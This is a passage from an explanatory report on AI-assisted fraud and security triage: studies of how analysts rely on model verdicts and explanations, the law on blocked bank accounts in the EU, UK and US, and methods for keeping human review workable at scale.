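The study measured only the time from when an analyst opened an incident to when she marked it as resolved, so quickly and wrongly dismissing an attack would have improved the result. Commonwealth Bank's threat-hunting figures also measure only speed. The time saved could still be valuable. The Microsoft researchers cite an estimate that analysts spend 2.7 hours a day resolving incidents. Saving 30% of that time would free about 49 minutes, which could go to the backlog of unopened alerts. A laboratory trial of Copilot with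 IT administrators, also by Microsoft, measured both speed and errors. Administrators using Copilot were about 31% faster and 35% more accurate, but they were doing a different kind of work.

Other studies of assistants in working security centres do not measure time saved or errors caught. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven each per month. The largest share, 31%, asked it to explain, analyse or write commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text. Most analysts seem to have used it as a reference, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations.

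Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant inside a working centre and studied it there for over a year. The more the analysts adapted it to their needs, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. They also worked more productively. Their trust may have grown because the assistant got better, or because people tend to think well of things they helped make. Distinguishing these explanations would require a record of the assistant's mistakes and how many of them the analysts caught.

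### Explaining the score to fraud analysts

A fraud analyst often sees the model's score beside the transaction, sometimes with an explanation. The explanation usually lists the features that raised or lowered the score, such as a delivery address far from the billing address. Two experiments tested whether such explanations help. Both used real purchases from the same large online retailer and the same three professional analysts, and both involved researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

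In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts information in stages. They first saw only the data about a purchase, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from one of three widely used methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter). The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding the explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

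The retailer's system suggests one reason why extra information made experts worse. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that software approved purchases with scores below 500 out of 1,000 and refused those above 617. Analysts mostly reviewed the purchases in between, which the model could not settle, so those who relied on the score were using it where it was least informative.

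Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and found no evidence that the explanations helped. Three of their changes probably matter most.

Half of the purchases in the first experiment's sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts review at work. An explanation that improved accuracy in the experiment could therefore reduce it at work. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they refuse an extra 10 of every 100 fraudulent purchases and an extra 6 of every 100 legitimate ones. If 50 of 100 purchases are fraudulent, analysts correctly refuse five more and wrongly refuse three more, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. If only 15 are fraudulent, they correctly refuse 1.5 more and wrongly refuse 5.1 more, so accuracy falls by 3.6 points.

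Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, which they call percent dollar regret:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue possible with perfect decisions

For a purchase worth v, a missed fraud counts as a loss of α × v. A wrongly refused purchase counts as a loss of (β + δ × λ) × v, where β is the probability of losing the sale, λ is the customer's expected later business as a multiple of the purchase, and δ is the probability of losing that later business. With illustrative values of α = 3, β = 0.5, λ = 3 and δ = 0.1, wrongly refusing a $200 purchase costs $160 and missing a $1,000 fraud costs $3,000. Accuracy would weight these two mistakes equally. However, this measure covers only the retailer's losses, so it includes the harm to a customer who cannot buy what she needs only as revenue the retailer might lose.

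The third change let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in their ordinary work. The colleague could investigate further or telephone the customer. An analyst who must either approve or refuse a purchase may rely on any hint available, but an explanation adds less when she can escalate instead.

The second experiment was also larger, with 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300, and it included random and irrelevant explanations as controls. It still could not rule out a small benefit from explanations. If analysts are right about 80% of the time, the difference in accuracy between two conditions has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and probably more when all the decisions come from three people. The explanations in both experiments were lists of features, and neither experiment tested the fluent paragraphs that language models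 now write to justify a verdict.

### When the assistant is wrong

A later trial, also by Microsoft, provides the most direct measurement of how often security analysts accept a wrong recommendation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that the company was preparing to sell. The agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious and gives a verdict with a short explanation.

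Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly divided them into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails, of which five were malicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A control group of 52 worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order as the first group but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

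The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono had to create some. He reversed the verdict on certain emails and attached an explanation that roughly fitted, such as one written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. He told the group with the agent that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

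| Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent who gave the same verdict | Analysts without it who gave the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

The last row is the most important. It shows that 17% of analysts missed the attack without the agent, and 46% missed it when the agent wrongly labelled it harmless. The sample is small, but the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 46 percentage points. The wrong label may not explain the whole increase, because analysts with the agent saw this email after the ones it had flagged, while the control group saw it at a random point in the queue. The third group could show how much the order mattered, but the paper does not give its results for these emails.

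Bono concludes that analysts do not "rubber stamp" the agent's accusations, because the difference in the third row is small enough to be chance. But each analyst saw only one such email, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 points less agreement to 25 points more. About half the analysts in both groups called the harmless email malicious. This result matters more for anyone a model wrongly accuses, because professional review would have cleared only about half of these emails. The emails were probably harder than average, since Bono needed ones that a false explanation would fit.

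In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. The agent produced 83% of that gain by removing harmless emails from the queue, as in the third row of the earlier illustration. That result assumes that analysts no longer look at anything the agent has cleared, and that the agent clears no attacks. With the 80% recall that Microsoft measured on larger samples, analysts and agent together found 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for analysts alone. After adjustment for experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant. The trial is too small to answer Bono's question of whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work.

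He argues that people should not review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. His own numbers allow a different conclusion. Take 1,000 reported emails, 200 of them attacks. At its measured accuracy, the agent clears 800 emails, including 40 attacks. If nobody reviews these, the organisation misses all 40. Analysts who see the agent's verdicts would find about 22 of them, but would also wrongly mark about 106 harmless emails as malicious. At 1.8 minutes an email, the review would take 24 hours, or a little over an hour for each attack found. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they add up to its total for the queue only if they are minutes.)

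Analysts who did not see the verdicts would find about 33 of the 40, but they would also wrongly mark about 266 harmless emails. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for emails, because a mistake means that somebody misses a newsletter. If the 266 were customer accounts, the bank would need a further check before it acted.

Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions, even though their redesigned agent missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. Their tests involved no people, so they cannot show how many of the remaining mistakes a reviewer would catch. Bono's trial suggests that a reviewer who has already read the agent's verdict might catch about half.

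Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. As they handed more work to the models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks that people miss because they rely too much on the output. The interviewers asked everyone about over-reliance as one of five listed risks, which partly explains its prominence. The participants still wanted to adopt the models, and some felt that competition left them little choice.

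### Who corrects a wrong recommendation

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, varies a good deal between people and settings. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something the software did not flag. A reviewer who confirms a mistaken freeze makes an error of commission. A reviewer who never looks at a theft because its score was low makes an error of omission, and no change to the screen that shows flagged cases will prevent it.

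Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than the participants in many user studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited people online for tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and the survey suggests that these participants had little reason to check the recommendations properly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.

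Bono's trial suggests that explanation is incomplete. His participants were professionals doing a task from their own field, and they could earn $85 instead of $35 by doing well. But he calculated the payment by multiplying each analyst's rank for speed by their rank for accuracy, so a careful analyst who took too long could earn less. Security centres that count closed cases create a similar incentive to work quickly.

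Training or selection may make reviewers less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. On the easy cases, the cadets' odds of following the wrong advice were about 60% lower, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in it and performance in practice rounds. The academy selects its cadets carefully and trains them in many things, so the comparison cannot show whether selection or a particular kind of training made the difference, or whether a bank could reproduce it.

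The way a system presents its advice is easier to change. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An explanation that points to the exact log entry behind a verdict might therefore reduce over-reliance. A paragraph saying that the sender's branding looks professional probably would not, because the analyst would have to examine the whole email to check it.

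*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A bank may let an employee confirm a block with one click but require her to write a justification and find a supervisor before she can lift it. If bank staff behave like the people in the experiment, this procedure will leave more innocent customers blocked, however good the evidence on the employee's screen.

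## What the law gives a customer whose account is blocked

At nine in the morning, a customer sends €2,400 to a builder she has never paid before. Her bank's fraud model gives the payment a high score, and software blocks her card and locks her out of the app until she proves her identity. No employee has looked at the case. She did hire the builder, and her rent is due from the same account at noon.

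A customer's rights when her bank blocks her account depend on where she lives and what the bank suspects. The bank can usually tell her if it thinks a thief is using her account, but telling her that it suspects her of money laundering may be a crime. Most of her rights also take days or weeks to produce a result, which is too late if her rent is due now.

### The notice she should get at once

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive gives the customer the soonest help. Under the directive, a bank's contract may let it block a card or log-in for objectively justified reasons, such as suspected fraud. The bank must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. Once the reasons no longer exist, the bank must lift the block or replace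 the card.

If the bank refuses a single payment, it must tell the customer by the end of the next business day. Where possible, it must also give the reason and explain how to correct a factual mistake.

The directive sets no fixed time limit for lifting a block. If the customer complains, the bank normally has 15 business days (three weeks) to answer, and 35 in exceptional cases.

### When a score is a decision

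Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affects" her. The article allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

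A bank might argue that its model only produces a number and that something else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the company gave her only a general outline, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision.

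The Court rejected SCHUFA's reading. According to the law firm Michalsons, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to begin, carry out or end a contract. The ruling relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, the Court's second reason was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not be required to explain it.

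The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the customer does not invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The bank must therefore have one of the three justifications before it blocks the account, whether or not the customer ever complains.

The ruling applies most directly when a bank buys fraud scores from an outside company. If the bank blocks nearly every account that the supplier scores above 900, the supplier may also be making an automated decision, and the customer could ask the supplier for an explanation. If the bank uses its own model and software blocks the account, this reasoning isn't needed, because the bank itself has plainly made an automated decision.

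Article 22 is harder to apply when a bank employee confirms each block. The Court did not rule on that situation, but its reasoning suggests that Article 22 would still apply if employees nearly always follow the score. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself that employees are merely deferring to the model, though, because they would also usually agree with an accurate one. A regulator would need to know what the employees looked at and whether they caught the mistaken flags.

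### Whether a temporary block is serious enough

Article 22 applies only if the block has a legal effect or affects the customer in a similarly significant way. Data protection authorities adopted guidelines for judging this in 2018, based on whether the decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

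A card payment that fails until the customer taps "yes, this was me" would not meet that test, but two weeks without any money almost certainly would. The customer in the example is somewhere between the two, and the courts have not been consistent about cases like hers.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on temporary blocks in a case brought by Uber drivers. Software had detected signs of fraud and shut a driver out of the app while staff investigated. The court held that a temporary block had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a stricter view of permanent dismissals for fraud, finding that human involvement in them had been little more than symbolic. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, but a bank would probably cite the 2021 one.

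The customer could cite the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which an operator refused a woman a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. If being refused such a contract is significant, losing access to a current account on rent day should be too. The comparison is imperfect, because the Austrian court had asked the CJEU about explanations, not about how serious a refusal has to be to count as significant.

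When an account is blocked, nobody knows how long the block will last. That depends largely on the bank, because the same block can take ten minutes to clear if somebody answers the telephone and two weeks if nobody does. A bank that wants to argue that its blocks are too brief to matter has to keep them brief and should be able to show how long they last. An average could mislead. If 95 customers in 100 regain access within an hour and the other five wait ten days, the average wait is about half a day, but those five have a strong claim under Article 22.

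The customer's circumstances also matter, because the 2018 guidelines recognise that a decision with little effect on most people can seriously affect someone vulnerable. For example, a block can leave a customer unable to pay her rent if all her wages go into that account and she has no savings at another bank. The software usually has no information about her other accounts, so the cautious course is to provide the Article 22 safeguards for every block that a customer cannot clear herself within minutes.

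### The bank's justification, and a proposal to make it easier

If Article 22 does apply, the bank will probably argue that automatic blocking is necessary for its contract with her. The speed of instant payments is a good argument for acting automatically at first, but a much weaker one on the third day, when an employee could have examined the case.

The bank could also rely on a law that authorises the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which lawmakers may authorise such decisions. The law must include safeguards, including suitable statistical methods and measures to keep errors low. But a general duty to monitor payments does not obviously authorise a bank to block a customer without human involvement. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether a national provision on credit scoring met the conditions for such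 a law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would drop the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording would instead list the circumstances in which a company may decide by automated means alone. Those circumstances would stay much the same, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds, but a court might interpret a permission more broadly than an exception.

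Member states resisted this part. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but eases the contract exception in a recital. The recital would make clear that a decision can be "necessary" even if a person could also have taken it. A blocked customer could then no longer argue that the bank should have used staff to make the initial decision, but she would still have the right to have a person look at the case afterwards.

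The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 applies until the two reach a deal, and the final wording may differ from the April version.

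### What explanation she can demand

A customer subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Dun & Bradstreet ruling settled much of what that means by requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

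A bank does not meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step in the calculation, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the customer that her payment would have gone through if she had paid the builder before, or if she had not registered a new phone the previous evening. She could then explain that the phone is hers and that she bought it on Sunday.

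This kind of explanation can still mislead, because a model may use hundreds of inputs and many different changes would have brought the score below the threshold. If the bank names only the telephone, the customer may never learn that her history of sending money abroad raised her score almost as much. A useful answer would give the few factors that mattered most in her case, including any the bank would find awkward to defend.

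If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. A bank worried that an explanation would help fraudsters could ask for the same procedure, although the ruling concerned trade secrets and other people's data.

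The right is too slow to help her with the rent, because the bank has a month to answer a request and can take two more months if the case is complex. By then the explanation is mostly useful for claiming compensation or preventing another block next month.

### Why the AI Act leaves fraud detection out

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. These duties include testing data quality, keeping logs and assigning trained people to oversee the system. A person affected by a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. The list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer blocked by a fraud model gets none of these protections from the Act.

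The Act's preamble lists credit scoring because it affects access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services. A blocked account can cut off all of these, so the exception for fraud models cannot rest on their doing less harm. The preamble offers little argument for the exception. It refers to systems that EU law provides for in order to detect fraud in financial services, which suggests that lawmakers did not want one law to burden systems that another law demands of banks. Thieves also change their methods quickly, and a bank that had to repeat a long assessment after each change to its model would fall behind them. That worry is reasonable, but lawmakers could have addressed it by imposing lighter duties instead of none.

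The exception depends on what the system is for. A bank that also used its fraud score to set overdraft limits would be assessing creditworthiness, and the system could count as high-risk again. The duties for credit scoring do not apply yet, though. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026) reports a deal on a new timeline for high-risk systems, which delays these duties until December 2027.

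The bank's other duties still apply. Under the GDPR, it must keep personal data accurate, assess the risks before it starts systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions about people, and tell the customer about automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Payments law requires it to notify her of the block. If she contacts the bank and a chatbot answers, the AI Act requires that she be able to tell it is a chatbot.

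### What the new payments regulation will change

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the directive. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and that Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Most of the rules will probably start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

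The EU's new payment rules, PSD3 and the PSR, will give banks more reasons to block accounts. Banks will have to monitor transactions on both the sending and the receiving side, according to PwC Legal (2026), and will have to do so in real time for instant transfers, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If a fraudster impersonates a customer's bank and tricks her into paying, the bank will have to refund her in full, provided that she promptly tells the bank and the police. This right does not cover romance or investment scams.

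In the earlier example, making the bank bear the whole loss instead of a tenth of it lowered its threshold for blocking from a 20% chance of fraud to about 2.4%. Victims of impersonation will be much better off. Customers who make unusual but honest payments can expect more checks, and the refund rule does not compensate them for a mistaken block.

The regulation sets a minimum for the evidence a bank needs before it acts. The receiving bank can withhold and return money when it has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud. Finologee, which sells software to banks, says that a mismatch between the recipient's name and account number is not enough alone. An unusual payment does not automatically count as suspicious either. The builder's new customer could cite this, since the case against her rested mostly on novelty.

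Banks will also have to share information about suspected fraud. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) notes that a bank must assess the information it receives before using it to decide whether to keep a customer. Under the Thai rule, by contrast, the second bank had to suspend money because the first was suspicious. If European banks assess the information properly, one bank's mistake should spread less easily to others.

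### The same morning in Britain

Britain inherited the EU's payments rules, so a bank in London must still tell a customer about the block and the reasons for it, with the same exceptions for security and the law. Britain no longer has the same rule as the EU on automated decisions.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now make a significant decision by automated means on almost any lawful basis, unless it uses specially protected data such as health or ethnicity. It must always tell the person about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British customer therefore has a weaker claim that the software should not have acted alone, but she can clearly insist that a person look at her case.

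The Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime, which companies can rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. But a company relying on one of them cannot make a significant decision by automated means alone. A bank that wants its software to block accounts without human involvement must therefore use another basis, such as its contract with the customer or an ordinary legitimate interest that it has weighed against the customer's.

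The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires companies to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, but does not define the phrase further. Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, reviewers must do more than routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider other relevant information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The clerk with forty seconds and a score would not meet that standard, so the bank would have to treat her approvals as automated decisions.

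The bank has a separate power to delay the payment to the builder. British banks normally have to deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 they have been able to delay one if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer into making it. If the bank received her order on Monday, it must have those grounds by the end of Tuesday and can hold the payment until the end of Friday. It must tell her by Tuesday that it is delaying the payment, why, and what it needs from her, unless the law forbids it to. It must also cover any interest and charges she incurs because of the delay.

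This is the best-designed rule in the set. It allows the bank to hold one payment instead of blocking the account, gives a person time to telephone the customer, and ends the hold on a fixed day. The bank must cover interest and charges caused by a mistake, but the rule does not compensate the customer if the builder gives her place to another client on Wednesday.

If a bank decides to close an account after blocking it, and the contract was made on or after 28 April 2026, it must give the customer at least 90 days' notice. It must also explain the decision in enough detail for her to understand it and tell her how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. There are exceptions for cases involving serious crime and for explanations that would break the law. Earlier contracts remain under the old rules, which require two months' notice. Banks don't have to give this notice before blocking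 an account, so it does little to help a customer who cannot use her account while she waits for it to close.

### Complaining from outside the bank

A British customer who is unhappy with the bank's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. For most complaints about payments, the bank has 15 business days to reply before she can do so. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, a broader test than whether the bank broke the law. The ombudsman can award compensation for losses and distress, and the bank must comply if the customer accepts the decision.

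The ombudsman can also accept evidence from the bank in confidence and give the customer only a summary. This treats fraud rules roughly as the Court of Justice's closed procedure treats trade secrets. The ombudsman, who is outside the bank, sees why the software blocked her, even if she does not. But she cannot correct a mistake in evidence she has never seen, so she depends on the ombudsman to ask whether the new telephone might be her own.

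The share of such complaints that the ombudsman upholds reflects a bank's treatment of customers more than its detection, so it cannot serve as the error rate of the bank's model. Customers whose blocks lasted an hour rarely complain, and some thieves complain in the hope of getting the money out. A complaint may also succeed because the bank took three weeks to lift a block that it was right to impose.

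### American deadlines

American law sets firm deadlines for some of the customer's problems and none for others. If she reports a theft from her account, her bank has the same ten business days or 45 calendar days to investigate that Bank of America had. The 45 days can become 90 for some transactions, including in-shop debit card purchases and payments abroad. Once the bank finishes, it must report the result within three business days and correct any error within one.

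These deadlines cover errors in electronic transfers, such as a payment the customer did not authorise, but the list of errors does not include freezes. A customer therefore knows when she should hear from the bank about a $600 theft, but not about the bank's own freeze on $6,000. If the bank holds a cheque for longer than usual, it must tell her why and when she can use the money. The consent orders against Wells Fargo and Bank of America filled part of the gap for freezes, but only at those two banks and while the orders lasted.

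### When the bank may not say why

Everything so far assumes that the bank suspects a thief. If it suspects the customer of laundering money, most of the rules requiring it to give reasons no longer apply.

A British bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the National Crime Agency. An employee who tells the customer about the report, when doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation, commits the offence of tipping off and can go to prison for up to two years. The bank may also need the agency's consent to move the money, and the agency has seven working days to answer. If it refuses, the bank cannot move the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend that by up to 186 more. A customer might therefore wait more than seven months to regain access or learn the reason for the block.

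The bank does not need strong evidence to suspect a customer, because English courts have held that a person suspects something if she thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. The 1-in-41 probability in the earlier example might well qualify. This standard suits a report, which only prompts the authorities to take a look, but it is low for withholding somebody's money.

*Shah v HSBC Private Bank* shows how hard it is for a customer to challenge a block afterwards. The bank delayed four of Jayesh Shah's transfers in 2006 and 2007 while it reported its suspicions and waited for consent, and would not tell him why. Shah said that news of the suspicion reached the authorities in Zimbabwe, who froze his investments there. He and his wife claimed losses of more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal allowed the case to go to trial because the bank had to prove that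 its staff had really been suspicious. In 2012 the High Court found that they had been, and dismissed the claim. It held that the contract implicitly allowed the bank to refuse Shah's instructions in these circumstances without telling him why.

The case depended on what particular employees had thought. A bank that left the whole matter to software would have no employee who could testify about the suspicion, so it has a practical reason to have a person form the suspicion before relying on it. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows automated decisions but requires meaningful human intervention before a bank refuses or ends a relationship with a customer. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except for anything concerning a report to the authorities.

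### What the bank could safely tell her

Banks have good reason to say little even when the law allows them to say more. A thief who learns that using a new phone raised his risk score will wait a week before using the next one. He can also open several accounts, provoke a block on each and compare the explanations. Giving one customer a detailed explanation can therefore expose others to fraud. Staff who are unsure what counts as tipping off also have a strong reason to say little, because they risk prosecution if they say too much and, at worst, a complaint if they say too little.

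The customer can argue that she often has the one fact that would settle the matter, but cannot supply it without knowing what the bank wants to know. A bank that doesn't explain the block is also less likely to discover its own mistakes. If it has confused her with somebody of the same name, for example, she would quickly notice an error that the bank may miss entirely.

The two cases conflict less than they appear to, because most of what she needs is of little use to a thief.

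| What the bank could tell her | How it helps her | How it could help a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| What it has blocked, and since when | She can warn her landlord and pay another way | Hardly; he finds out when his next payment fails |
| Which payment set off the check | She can confirm that she made it | Hardly, for the same reason |
| What she must provide, and how long staff need | She can find her documents and plan the week | He can prepare forged documents |
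| The main factor, such as a new telephone | She can correct a wrong assumption | He can avoid that factor next time |
| The exact weights and threshold | Very little | He can keep his payments just below the threshold |
| Whether it has reported her for suspected laundering | She could consult a lawyer | He can move the money and destroy evidence |

In nearly every fraud case, the bank could give the customer the information in the first three rows, and the fourth once she has proved who she is. It should not disclose the weights or the threshold. The law generally determines whether it can disclose the information in the last row.

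If the bank explains every fraud check, a customer who gets no explanation can guess that it has reported her. Suppose it blocks 100 accounts and has reported the owners of five. If it gives the other 95 customers full reasons, the five can be certain they have been reported. If it gives reasons to only 60 of the 95, 40 customers get none, and each of them has a 1-in-8 chance of being one of the five. This protects the secrecy of the reports much better, but it denies 35 customers an explanation they could have had.

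A bank can reduce that disadvantage by sending all 100 customers the same message, which gives practical information about the block, lists the documents the bank accepts and gives a date by which somebody will contact them. The message does not reveal whether the bank has made a report, provided that the bank also contacts the five by that date. The bank can then give the other 95 their individual reasons by telephone, after an identity check. A customer who hears nothing specific cannot easily compare her call with anyone else's.

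## Methods for keeping review and appeal workable at high volume

A bank that promises every blocked customer an answer by a certain date needs enough staff to keep the promise. It can reduce the work by using milder actions and testing its models before applying them to all customers. It also has to look for its own mistakes, because most never reach a reviewer. Banks and their suppliers already use some of the methods below, but most published tests are simulations.

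### Freeze last, and let blocks expire

A bank can match the severity of an action to its confidence by applying the cost threshold to each step up in severity. It should choose a harsher action only if the benefit of stopping more thefts outweighs the extra harm to innocent customers. All costs and effects in the table are illustrative, including the assumed cost of 2,000 per theft.

| Action | Cost if the customer is innocent | Share of thefts it stops | Worthwhile when the probability of theft is above |
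|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hold on one payment | 10 | 60% | 0.9% |
| Block until an identity check | 50 | 90% | 6% |
| Freeze | 500 | 100% | 69% |

Replacing the identity check with a freeze stops another 10% of thefts, which saves 200 on average when a theft is real, but it costs an innocent customer another 450. The freeze is therefore worthwhile only when the probability of theft is above 450/650, or 69%. If the bank could only freeze the account or do nothing, freezing would be worthwhile from 20%. Milder actions therefore spare many customers a freeze, even if the model is no more accurate. For scams, where the customer would pass the identity check, a hold is more useful than a block.

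Businesses that take card payments can already buy software that varies its response with a payment's risk score. According to Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, users of the company's Radar product can block payments above one score and ask for extra authentication within a chosen range of scores. This is evidence that graduated actions are practical, but not of how well they work, because Stripe sells the product.

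Setting account blocks to expire shifts the harm of a review backlog from customers to the bank. Each block ends unless a person examines the case and renews it, rather than lasting until somebody lifts it. A backlog then exposes the bank to fraud, which gives it a reason to hire more reviewers.

Brazil has time limits like these for Pix, its instant payment system. According to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), the paying bank can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the payment goes through. The receiving bank can also block suspicious incoming money for up to 72 hours.

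Letting payments through by default is risky, because banks seldom recover the money. In 2025 Brazil's recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the value of accepted claims. Zeimarani and colleagues used the central bank's data to build a simulator of Pix and test how banks might use their analysts. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst had dealt with them. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when alerts arrived cut this to 2%. Blocking every payment above a fixed score did better than a rule that took account of the queue, but that advantage disappeared when the team was halved.

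The simulator assumes that every bank follows the same rule. It also sets the harm of a wrong block at 50 reais plus 2% of the payment, or about 58 reais for an average transfer of 414 reais. That may be enough for a delayed purchase but would not cover an unpaid rent bill.

Automatic expiry of account blocks protects customers only if renewing a block takes some thought. If a reviewer can renew 50 blocks with one click, those blocks will last as long as ones with no time limit. The bank could require reviewers to support each renewal with evidence that the software did not have when it blocked the account. A thief who knows the time limit may wait for it to pass, so the bank could still hold large payments to new recipients after a freeze expires.

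### Trial runs, staged release and caps

In a trial run, such as Microsoft's audit mode, a new model scores live cases without acting on them. Because the payments go through, the bank later learns which ones customers report as fraud. It learns nothing about payments that its existing controls stop, and criminals have no reason to change their methods until the new model starts blocking payments.

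A bank also has to decide when it has enough evidence to let a model act. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes making this decision separately for each action. A model scores payments and sorts them into those it would approve, those it would block and those it would leave to people. Staff also check a random sample of the cases that software would otherwise handle alone. The bank automates an action only if the sample shows, with enough statistical confidence, that the action's error rate is below a limit set in advance. Otherwise, people decide those cases.

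If the sample contains no errors, the number of checks needed is

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

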